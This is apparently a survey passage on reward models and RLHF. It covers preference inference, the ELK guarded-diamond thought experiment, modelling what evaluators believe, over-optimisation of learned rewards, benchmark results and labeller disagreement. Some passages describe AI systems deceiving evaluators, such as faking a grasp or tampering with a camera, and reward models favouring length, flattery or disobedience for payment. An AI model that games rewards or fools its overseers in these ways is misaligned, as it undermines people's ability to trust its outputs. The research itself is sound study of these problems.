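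The table predicts the person perfectly, so a model that follows it will make the same mistakes as the person. To do better, the model needs an account of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano calls this account, the error model, "the main affair". We cannot choose between error models by their accuracy, because different ones predict the same behaviour when each is paired with a suitable goal.

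In practice, researchers make a simple assumption, such as that people choose at random with a bias towards better options. The standard formula for reward models assumes this. Christiano accepts that it can work in narrow tasks where people act almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p. R gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. If π is the behaviour, then p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every π and every R, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore the reward and always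 produce π.

Many descriptions therefore fit the labeller who approves long patches with tidy comments, and they all predict the same verdicts. The first three rows of the table below follow the paper's constructions, as do the reversal of the fourth row in the fifth and the predictions the rows share.

| What the labeller wants | How she acts on it | What would serve her better |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She gives these verdicts regardless | Nothing |
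| To give exactly these verdicts | Perfectly | Copying her |
| To avoid giving these verdicts | She fails every time | Doing the opposite |
| Working code | She mistakes tidy code for working code | Checking whether the code works |
| Broken code | She mistakes tidy code for broken code | Breaking the code |

Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, does not rule out the odd rows. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Given any goal and planner that fit the behaviour, a short program can calculate the behaviour and build any of the first three rows from it, so those rows are never much more complex than the simplest explanation. Turning the fourth row into the fifth only requires reversing two signs.

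They also argue that a sensible explanation, like the one in the fourth row, is considerably more complex than the first three because it has to specify the strength of every human bias. This is a conjecture, which they support with evidence such as the disagreement between cultures about what counts as rational. If the shortest program for human behaviour worked through people's real goals and biases, Occam's razor might favour the sensible explanation, though the reversed explanation would be only slightly longer.

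The ambiguity is harmless when prediction is the only aim. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the theorem with physics, where scientists can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions. But two goals that predict the same behaviour can require opposite actions from a model that is meant to help.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a minimal set of the assumptions people share, together with enough data, would make it possible to infer what people want and where they go wrong. People constantly make these judgements about each other and often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity.

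Suppose we make the modest assumption that people usually choose what they want when they can check the outcome for themselves. The labeller judges 95% of short patches correctly, so we can then rule out the idea that she wants broken code. But we still can't tell whether she approves of tidy long patches by mistake or because she likes tidiness. To find out, we would need another assumption or another kind of evidence, such as how she reacts when a tidy patch fails.

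### The guarded diamond

Labels can leave more than one rule open even for plain questions of fact, which avoid the problem of unknown goals. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), illustrates this with an imaginary vault in which an AI system guards a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos they would rate highly.

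Some sequences of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a false picture in front of the camera. The video would look as good to people as one of a safe diamond.

To forecast the false picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The report's goal is to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Nobody can reliably label the cases that fool people, so the simplest plan is to train the reporter only on cases where people are sure what happened and rely on easy-to-hard generalisation for the rest.

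At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* finds the relevant facts in the predictor's calculations and puts them into words. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
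|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a false picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like those in the top two rows, where the two reporters agree. Both reporters therefore have the same training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so the labels favour neither. Any labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator, as they did the perfect copy in the worked example.

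Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would work in the worst case. One side proposes a method, and the other tries to describe a possible situation, however unlikely, in which it would produce the wrong reporter. A counterexample therefore shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice.

One of their proposals is to take labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observer, and then labels the case. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer on this training case, while the translator gives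 the right one.

The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a far more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. If the predictor detects a trick that the operator could have thought of, this reporter detects it too, so it fits the new labels as well as the translator does. It fails when the AI system finds an attack that depends on facts no person knows, such as an obscure physical effect in the camera's transistors. A human operator can't produce training examples of such attacks.

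Another proposal penalises complicated reporters. This favours the translator only if the translator, which needs something like a dictionary, is simpler than the simulator, which needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the human model stays the same size. If the predictor describes the room in terms of atoms, translating its calculations into statements about diamonds could be more complicated than imitating a person.

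The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later idea that uses pairs of worlds with identical videos. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so rewarding different answers would count against it. A reporter might still earn that reward by responding to some difference unrelated to the diamond. Other researchers have tried to find the truth in a model's internal representations without using labels, in experiments covered later.

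### Modelling what the evaluator believes

The evaluators in the vault example give misleading feedback because they have a false belief about what happened. A developer who knew what they believed could interpret the feedback correctly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and people approved because they thought it had grasped it. A developer who knows about this mistake can treat the approval as evidence that people want the ball grasped, instead of rewarding the hand for blocking the view.

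In Lang and Forré's model, a person gives a weight to each feature of the AI's behaviour that they care about. The behaviour's true value is the sum of each feature's actual strength times its weight. The person's rating is the same sum, calculated with the strengths they believe the features have.

Suppose the features are "ball grasped" and "jerky movement". An evaluator gives 5 points to a video in which she believes the hand grasped the ball smoothly, and 3 points to one in which she believes it grasped the ball with one unit of jerkiness. Her weights must then be 5 for grasping and −2 for jerkiness. If the hand in the smooth video never touched the ball, that video's true value is 0.

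The developer cannot always work out the weights from the feedback. If the evaluator believed that every video showed a grasp with one unit of jerkiness, and gave each 3 points, the developer would learn only that the two weights add up to 3. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to span the combinations of features that can occur.

The method gives a developer the error model that Christiano asks for, but only if the developer already knows which features people care about and what those people believed. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has all of this information. They prove that a less exact model of beliefs can be enough if it can represent everything the true one can, and they suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large pre-trained network. Their work is theoretical, and the suggestion depends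 on finding a workable way to translate between the network's concepts and the person's, which resembles the direct translator's task.

Evaluators also have beliefs about what an AI system will do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road, while someone who expects errors prefers the longer one, even if they care equally about speed and safety. A reward model trained only on their choices would represent them as having different values.

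In a simpler example from the same paper, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one leads to a further decision that earns 10 if made correctly and −10 if not. The risky action is better only if the trained system will make that decision correctly more than half the time. A labeller who assumes the system will always decide correctly will recommend the risky action even to a system that would be wrong most of the time.

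Dandekar and colleagues show that if a labeller misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, and the trained system follows all the stated preferences, the system loses at most δ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the value of a reward one step later relative to an immediate one. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 10. In an experiment, they also changed participants' preferences by influencing what the participants believed about the system's abilities. Developers might therefore get better labels by telling labellers how capable the system is.

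### How optimisation finds rare errors

A reward model that is almost always right can still lead to bad behaviour, because training pushes the language model towards whatever gets the highest score. The rule by which the trained system chooses its outputs is called its policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that for any fixed average error of the reward model, there are data distributions on which the error is that low but the resulting policy is far from the best available.

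For example, suppose that true values range from 0 to 1, and that the reward model scores every answer correctly except one, which is worth 0 but gets a score of 10. If that answer makes up one in 10,000 of the training distribution, the average error is 10/10,000 = 0.001. A system that maximises the score will still give the worthless answer every time. Making the answer rarer in training would lower the average error further without changing the system's behaviour.

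Fluri and colleagues also prove that, for a given distribution, a low enough error guarantees a good policy. In the example, suppose every possible answer makes up at least a share p of the training distribution. If the average error is E, the error on any single answer is at most E/p. The top-scoring answer can be overrated, and the best answer underrated, by up to that amount, so the system falls short of the best by at most 2E/p. With p = 1/10,000, guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.000005. A prompt has so many possible replies that p is close to zero, so the guarantee would require an impossibly accurate reward model.

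Developers usually limit the damage by penalising the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures remain possible under such penalties. A later section covers experiments on how much over-optimisation occurs in practice.

In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant argues that an approximate reward model can be good enough if it is approximately right everywhere. The other wonders whether a huge variety of examples could achieve that. A trillion examples of happy people might specify every aspect of happiness that matters and leave open only unimportant ones, such as whether the people have biological bodies or are computer emulations. But the examples would also have to exclude a world of figures that act as if they are having fun but aren't conscious. If everyone in the training data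 who appears to be having fun is also conscious, the labels don't show that consciousness matters.

### Low stakes and fresh labels

These problems are less serious if developers can correct the model before its mistakes do much harm. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano considers a setting where no small number of decisions matters much, and only average behaviour over a long period counts. When the cases change, the model may do badly until developers label the new cases and retrain it. They don't need to anticipate difficult cases, because they can label the ones that arise.

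The formal version compares the system with an ideal one that is just as capable and does what people want. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss to grow no faster than ρk√T, so that the average loss per decision is at most proportional to ρk/√T. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and leaving out constant factors, this bound is 1 after 10,000 decisions, which guarantees nothing because no decision can lose more than 1. After 100 million decisions it is 0.01.

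Christiano can derive such a bound only for convex training problems, where every local optimum is also a global one. Training neural networks is not convex, though he expects something similar to hold for them in practice. The bound also becomes useless when ρ is large. If a single action can destroy something irreplaceable or stop people from retraining the system, new labels arrive too late to prevent the harm.

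The argument also assumes that the labels measure what people want. If labellers misjudge the new cases, as they did the long patches, each round of retraining teaches the model their latest mistakes. Christiano notes that a world without high-stakes decisions could still deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

The quality of the labels may also fall as the cases change. Even ratings of ordinary experiences can be unreliable. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant describes a theme park visit in which queues took up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the later memory. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), the computer engineer Wei Dai expects greater trouble in unfamiliar situations, where he argues that people's values may fail just as trained models do under distribution shift. An AI system that faithfully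 follows people's wishes could still give them new powers and options faster than their moral thinking can adapt.

The unfamiliar scans that the radiologist misreads in the earlier example have a correct reading, which a specialist might supply. For a moral question that nobody has faced before, there may be no specialist to ask. A model could then predict exactly what people would say, and they might still reject that answer after more experience.

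## Held-out tests: predicting judgements on familiar cases

Developers usually use a held-out test to measure how well a reward model predicts judgements on familiar cases. They keep some pairs of answers out of its training, then count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Random guessing would be right half the time.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model is the formula σ(r(a) − r(b)) from the first section, which turns the scores of answers a and b into the probability that a person prefers a. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking items from paired comparisons. If a scores 1.5 and b scores 0.5, the probability is σ(1) = 0.73. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, so it is 0.31 if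 she chose a and 1.31 if she chose b.

The formula's probabilities depend only on the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. The formula also places every answer on a single scale. If a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time, the formula implies that a beats c 88% of the time.

A single scale cannot distinguish hesitation from disagreement. Suppose 60% of labellers firmly prefer a short answer and 40% firmly prefer a long one. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would be the same if every labeller were unsure and chose the short answer 60% of the time.

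### Results from 2020 and 2022

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked labellers to pick the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post, and collected about 65,000 comparisons. In a test on pairs where both summaries came from the same small model, the larger of the two main reward models agreed with a labeller 70.8% of the time, while labellers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time. Doubling the number of training comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8.

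*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the same approach for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking gave up to 36 comparisons. The researchers split the data by user, so nobody's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

They also tested whether the reward model had merely learned the habits of particular labellers. They split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% for labellers whose judgements were in the training data to 69.6% for the group left out, although all the labellers belonged to the same small team. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

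### How agreement limits accuracy

A model can match labellers more often than they match each other without understanding the task any better than they do. Suppose a share p of labellers would choose the more popular answer in a pair. A model that always picks the more popular answer matches a random labeller with probability p. Two random labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lower than p unless the labellers as a group are unanimous or evenly split.

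The highest possible accuracy depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If each labeller has an 83.6% chance of picking the more popular response on every pair, labellers agree 72.6% of the time, as they did for InstructGPT, and the best possible model scores 83.6%. But labellers who are unanimous on 45.2% of pairs and evenly split on the rest also agree 72.6% of the time, and then no model can score above 72.6% unless it knows which labeller it is predicting. Any other pattern with the same agreement rate puts the limit between these two figures. The reward model's 72.4% could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to about 11 points below the limit.

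Stiennon and colleagues had several people judge some of the same pairs, which gives a more direct estimate of how predictable a labeller's verdict is. The combined verdict of at least three labellers matched another labeller's 74.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the reward model. The model probably had room to improve, although each figure has a standard error of about two points.

Accuracy also falls when the answers are harder to tell apart. When both summaries came from a model already trained with human feedback, labellers agreed on only about 60% of pairs and the reward model's accuracy was 62.3%. Accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the agreement rate for the same pairs.

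### Tests of preference and tests of correctness

Researchers now also compare reward models on public benchmarks. These are not strictly held-out, because each developer trains on different data. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, treats comparisons set aside from its training dataset as familiar and *RewardBench 2* as unfamiliar. Benchmarks also differ in how they determine the right answer, which can be by people's preferences or by checking correctness.

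*RewardBench* (2024) introduced an early benchmark of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Reward models soon scored close to the maximum. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists a score of 95.0 for INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model. It also notes that the developers of Skywork, a series of openly available reward models, removed 4,957 comparisons from a training set because they overlapped with the benchmark's prompts. Such overlap can inflate a score, since the model may have been trained on the test prompts.

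Malik and colleagues built *RewardBench 2* mostly from unpublished prompts by real users. It has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. INF-ORM scored 76.5% on it. The new format explains part of the drop, because a model that wins each comparison 95% of the time would beat all three wrong answers only 0.95³ = 86% of the time, if the comparisons were independent.

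A Skywork model with 8 billion parameters had the highest score in the 2025 paper, 84.1%. It did best at spotting off-topic answers (98.4%) and worst at judging whether answers followed precise instructions (66.3%), such as avoiding the letter u. A program checked whether answers followed these instructions. The labels for factual accuracy depended on two language models agreeing, with spot checks by the researchers, so even a correctness test can contain labelling mistakes.

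*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced PPE, a benchmark with a part for each kind of test. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), the preference part has 16,038 pairs. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and 32 responses to each prompt.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) reports results on the preference part of PPE, in a version marked "ZH" (the usual code for Chinese), and on two private sets of human-labelled comparisons. The table lists these results alongside the same two reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2*.

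| Test | What decides the right answer | Score from guessing | Skywork V2, 8 billion parameters | Skywork Gemma v0.2, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Correctness | 25% | 84.1% | 75.3% |
| PPE Preference, "ZH" | Human preference | 50% | 79.6% | 57.6% |
| Private set, questions | Human preference | 50% | 64.0% | 56.1% |
| Private set, writing | Human preference | 50% | 76.3% | 66.5% |

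The 27-billion-parameter model usually picked the correct answer out of four, but on two of the three preference tests it was only six to eight percentage points better than guessing. A good score on correctness is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts preferences. The low preference scores are harder to interpret without knowing how often people agreed about the pairs in those tests.

Neither kind of score reliably predicts how useful a reward model will be in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the top models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse results after RLHF.

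### Disagreement as information

Labellers may disagree because one of them has made a mistake or because they value different things. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, call legitimate disagreement *human label variation*. They count a label as an error if the labeller had no valid reason for it, for instance because they misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button. Clearer instructions can reduce errors, but variation remains when a task is ambiguous or depends on taste.

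One of the Reddit posts in Stiennon and colleagues' data came from a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. Labellers compared two summaries of the post. The first covered more of her worries but wrongly included doubts about trying on dresses. The second was accurate but included only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second. They could all have read the post carefully and weighed accuracy and coverage differently.

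Most preference datasets don't record such a split, because developers collect one label per comparison or merge several into one. Merging helps when the disagreement is random error. In the summary data, a majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that discussion could settle many disagreements about summaries, though some researchers may just have given way.

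Xu and colleagues argue that merging labels often creates a false consensus. They cite Zhang et al. (2025), a different team from the one behind the chess experiments, who analysed the datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Zhang et al. found disagreement in more than 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error. Training on merged labels can then reward a decisive answer to a contested question as much as a decisive answer to a question people agree on. Xu and colleagues want developers to publish each labeller's judgements, and they think the variation is worth preserving even if it doesn't improve the model.

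There is also evidence that using the size of the majority in training improves the model. If five labellers vote 5–0, their preference is probably stronger than if they vote 3–2. *ResponseRank* used this agreement as a signal of preference strength and scored 3.0 percentage points higher on *RewardBench 2* than the plain Bradley–Terry method. It matched that method's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. *RewardBench 2* measures correctness, so the size of a majority can be informative even when a question has a right answer.

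*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict what suits a particular person. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, did not exceed 76% accuracy in any subject area. An "oracle" used for comparison was nearly perfect, so noisy test labels cannot explain much of the shortfall. Some models given no information about the person still did better than chance, which the paper attributes to an overlap between personal and widely shared preferences.

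Whether to merge labels should depend on the question. A patch either works or doesn't, so a vote among labellers with independent errors is useful. If half of users want blunt replies and half want gentle ones, a model trained on the merged labels will suit only some of them. But a developer may not know why labellers disagreed in a given case. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that separating error from legitimate variation is still hard in practice, and that preserving variation costs more.

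### Finding mislabelled comparisons

Developers can look for errors directly if they have a small set of labels that they trust. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated how each training comparison affected a reward model's loss on such a set. An influence function gives the change in this loss if the comparison d counted slightly more in training:

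influence(d) = −g_trusted · H⁻¹ g_d

Here g_d measures how the loss on d changes with each of the model's parameters, and g_trusted measures the same for the trusted set. H contains the second derivatives of the training loss. A comparison with a positive influence makes the model worse on the trusted set, so it may be mislabelled. Calculating H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a large model, so the researchers used an approximation.

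The researchers tested the method on data from Anthropic in which people had chosen the more helpful of two replies. To look for a bias towards long replies, they chose a trusted set in which the preferred reply was both helpful and short. They then took the 100 comparisons with the most harmful influence, along with 100 random ones, and asked people to check the labels.

| Comparisons checked | Wrong label | Correct label | Tie |
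|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most harmful influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method found wrong labels in 47% of the comparisons it flagged, more than three times the rate found by random checking. The researchers selected those comparisons for their harmful influence, so 47% is not an error rate for the whole dataset. The random sample gives a better estimate, 13% (95% confidence interval roughly 8% to 21%). Deleting all the flagged comparisons would also have discarded 38 correct labels.

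The result also depends on the trusted set. When Min and colleagues took that set from a different dataset, the method became much worse at finding errors they had planted. The people who checked the labels could have had their own preferences about length, so some of the "wrong" labels may be legitimate disagreements.

### Systematic errors in the labels

As with the code patches, a reward model that learns a bias its labellers share will usually do better on a held-out test, because the test labels contain the bias too.

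Suppose labellers choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A model that picks at random will match 50% of the labels, while one that always picks the longer answer will match 60%, so the most accurate model always follows a preference that labellers hold only mildly. A model trained with Bradley–Terry can still predict the correct probability of 60%, but it does this by scoring every longer answer 0.41 higher, and a language model trained on those scores can raise its score just by writing more.

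Stiennon and colleagues measured how often labellers and the reward model chose the longer of two summaries from their larger model. Labellers chose it 56.9% of the time and the reward model 60.3%. The reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of the pairs, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (70.8%). The agreement rate alone would not alert a developer to the reward model's stronger preference for length.

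A longer summary can be better because it covers more of the post. To separate length from quality, the researchers asked labellers to improve existing summaries and had other people compare the improved versions with the originals.

| Improved version is | People prefer it | Reward model prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than the original | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Shorter than the original | 76.2% | 66.0% |

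(The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for the shorter versions, 76.4% and 62.6%.) The gap between the rows is 12 points for people and 23 for the reward model. Part of the human gap may be justified, since shortening a summary might improve it less than adding missing information. But the reward model's larger gap suggests it exaggerated the labellers' preference for length.

The evidence for the other two biases is less direct. Xu and colleagues write that comparisons tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers, and cite Kaufmann et al. (2023) without giving a figure. A labeller who can't check a claim may take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge, and a reward model could then predict her choices by scoring tone.

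Min and colleagues created a bias towards agreeing with the user by switching 4.17% of the training labels to favour flattering or agreeable replies. Their method ranked a random switched label above a random unswitched one 71% of the time, compared with 80% in a similar experiment on length. This shows that the bias is harder to detect than length bias, but the experiment doesn't measure how common it is among real labellers. A later section covers the excessive agreeableness of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

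A held-out test can show that a model predicts the judgements of a particular group of labellers on a particular kind of pair. If the researchers also hold out some labellers, the test can show that the model predicts the judgements of similar people. It can't show whether the labellers were right, or whether the model relies on the quality of an answer or on a feature that usually accompanies quality. To find out, researchers need pairs in which quality and that feature conflict, such as the shortened summaries, and a trustworthy way to decide which answer is better.

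## Transfer tests: judgements in new domains and under optimisation

A reward model can face unfamiliar cases for two reasons. Users may bring new topics, languages or ways of asking. Training can also create unfamiliar cases, because a language model that learns to earn high scores produces outputs less and less like the ones people judged.

Researchers study new topics by training a reward model on one dataset and testing it on another. They study the effect of optimisation by optimising outputs against a reward model and checking the results with a judge they trust more. Both designs measure extrapolation to novel cases, and both require a person or a stand-in who can still tell which answer is better there.

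### The GENIES benchmark

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, asked how a reward model trained on instructions that people can check would judge instructions that they can't. Nobody can measure that directly, so the team built 69 distribution shifts as analogies for it.

Each shift pairs a source dataset with a target dataset. Every item has an instruction, a response that follows it and one that doesn't, and the reward model has to pick the better response. The model trains only on the source and is then tested on the target. ChatGPT wrote about a third of the datasets, and the rest came wholly or partly from existing ones. A student who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with the intended answers 93.8% of the time on average.

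In the "extreme" shifts, the target simply looks very different from the source. Examples include going from Python problems to questions on US history, from English to Spanish, and from common tasks to invented puzzles. (Some go from easy to hard versions of a task, which is the subject of the next section.)

The "probing" shifts separate features that go together in the source. In one pair, the better response is always the shorter one in the source and the longer one in the target. In another, the source instructions are ordinary, while the target instructions mention a reward for disobeying, such as $100 for answering in capital letters when told not to.

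Low accuracy on a target could mean that the reward model generalised badly, or that the underlying language model can't do the task at all, perhaps because it saw little Spanish in pre-training. To tell these apart, Clymer and colleagues also tuned the same language model on up to 650 examples of the target task. They removed misleading cues, such as the offers of money, from some of these examples so that the model couldn't learn to rely on them. The resulting accuracy, T, estimates what the model is capable of. If S is its accuracy after training on the source alone, then

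elicitation = S / T.

A reward model trained on Python problems was right on 84% of the history questions, which gave an elicitation of 87%.

Some of that success may owe nothing to the training. The team therefore used a baseline that always picks the response with the lower *perplexity*, meaning the one that the language model finds less surprising. With Z as the baseline's accuracy,

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T.

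If S is 80%, Z is 60% and T is 95%, differential elicitation is 20/95, or 21%.

The main experiments used LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The reward models did well on many of the extreme shifts. For example, a reward model trained on normal Python reached an elicitation of 96% on problems in an altered Python syntax.

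Reward models did much worse on the probing shifts than on the extreme ones. After training on ordinary instructions, a reward model preferred responses that disobeyed the instruction in exchange for $100. It also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and answers that repeated common human misconceptions. The rule "prefer the response that follows the instruction" would have fitted the training labels, but the model had learned a different rule that also fitted them. The extreme shifts had not exposed this because the two rules usually give the same result on them.

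Averaged across all the shifts, the reward model chose the correct response in 66% of target cases but agreed with the perplexity baseline in 70%. It was better at predicting which response looked like ordinary text than which one followed the instruction.

It might have learned this habit from source datasets in which the less surprising response was usually the better one. But the baseline's accuracy on a source dataset only weakly predicted how often it and the baseline made the same mistakes on the target (a correlation of 0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning more easily picks up features that are common in pre-training text, though they call their evidence for this weak. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones, though the largest model was only about ten times the size of the smallest.

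For the final benchmark, the team chose 15 varied shifts on which standard fine-tuning did poorly, and compared several training methods. Mass Mean Shift did best, with a differential elicitation of 12%, compared with 4% for LoRA and a rough ceiling of 48%. It finds the direction in the model's internal activations that separates good responses from bad ones on average, and scores new responses along that direction. LoRA extrapolated less well to these novel cases even though it was more accurate than Mass Mean Shift, at 94% to 86%, when the training and test data were of the same kind.

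The comparison is somewhat unfair to LoRA, because the team picked shifts on which LoRA was already known to fail. Across the wider collection, the two methods tied at 7% on the extreme shifts, and Mass Mean Shift led 14% to 9% on the probing shifts. Even Mass Mean Shift was near or below chance on 6 of the 15 benchmark shifts.

### Rewritten prompts and new preferences

Tests from 2025 and 2026 use newer reward models and often much smaller changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) rewrote comparisons from the first RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some changes were natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others were more adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the faulty one.

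A benchmark can overstate a reward model's accuracy. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from above 95% to 73% in one case, so part of the original score must have come from the formatting. Rankings also changed. The conventional reward model that was most accurate on the original comparisons lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

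Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy. They paraphrased each training response a as a′ and added a penalty to the training loss,

α(r(x, a) − r(x, a′))²,

which discourages the model from giving the two versions different scores. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares a reward model trained in this way with a standard one.

| Type of comparison | Standard: original | Standard: rewritten | With penalty: original | With penalty: rewritten |
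|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original comparisons but raised it on the rewritten ones, except in safety. Although the training used only paraphrases, most of the benefit carried over to other kinds of rewriting. The model still lost almost 16 points on reasoning.

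In these tests the right answer stays the same while the wording changes. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) instead keeps the answers fixed and changes what the user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then a prompt to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, the user wants a precise legal definition in one prompt and an explanation to give teenagers at a safety workshop in another. A reward model that ranked the four answers in the same order for every prompt would get 50% of the pairwise comparisons right and pick the best answer 25% of the time.

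The best of 24 reward models got 69.97% of the comparisons right and picked the best answer 49.27% of the time. So it responded to the stated preference but often gave more weight to something else. The test measures how well reward models follow preferences as language models describe them. People checked a random 20% of the tasks, but the test doesn't show whether real users would have chosen the same answers.

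### Other languages and the coverage of the training data

*mR3* (2025) reports that reward models still do worse in other languages than in English. Even where they rank answers well, their scores may not be comparable between languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) gave reward models the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. The models tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web, such as Hindi and Hebrew, than in English or Italian.

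The Bradley–Terry formula allows a reward model's scores to be shifted in one language relative to others, since adding five points to every score in Ukrainian would not change the training loss. Such a shift would matter to a developer who uses one cut-off score to filter answers in every language.

Zhou and colleagues set a cut-off that half of all answers would pass. On the safety questions, a Skywork reward model ranked 93% of pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed the cut-off. For a question asking why free speech leads to hate speech, the worse answer, which accepted the premise, failed in English with a score of −4.51 but passed in Ukrainian translation with 3.57.

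Separate cut-offs for each language would help only if the filter could recognise the language. The researchers wrapped Hindi content in English text, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of these mixed prompts as English. The share of answers that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

How well a reward model transfers seems to depend heavily on what its training data cover. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports an experiment with four simple reward models, each trained on 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset and then tested on the UltraFeedback dataset. The models trained on two datasets of helpfulness and safety judgements separated good answers from bad ones by reasonably large margins, but they did worse on the test than the model trained on SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments, whose comparisons had more in common with the test cases.

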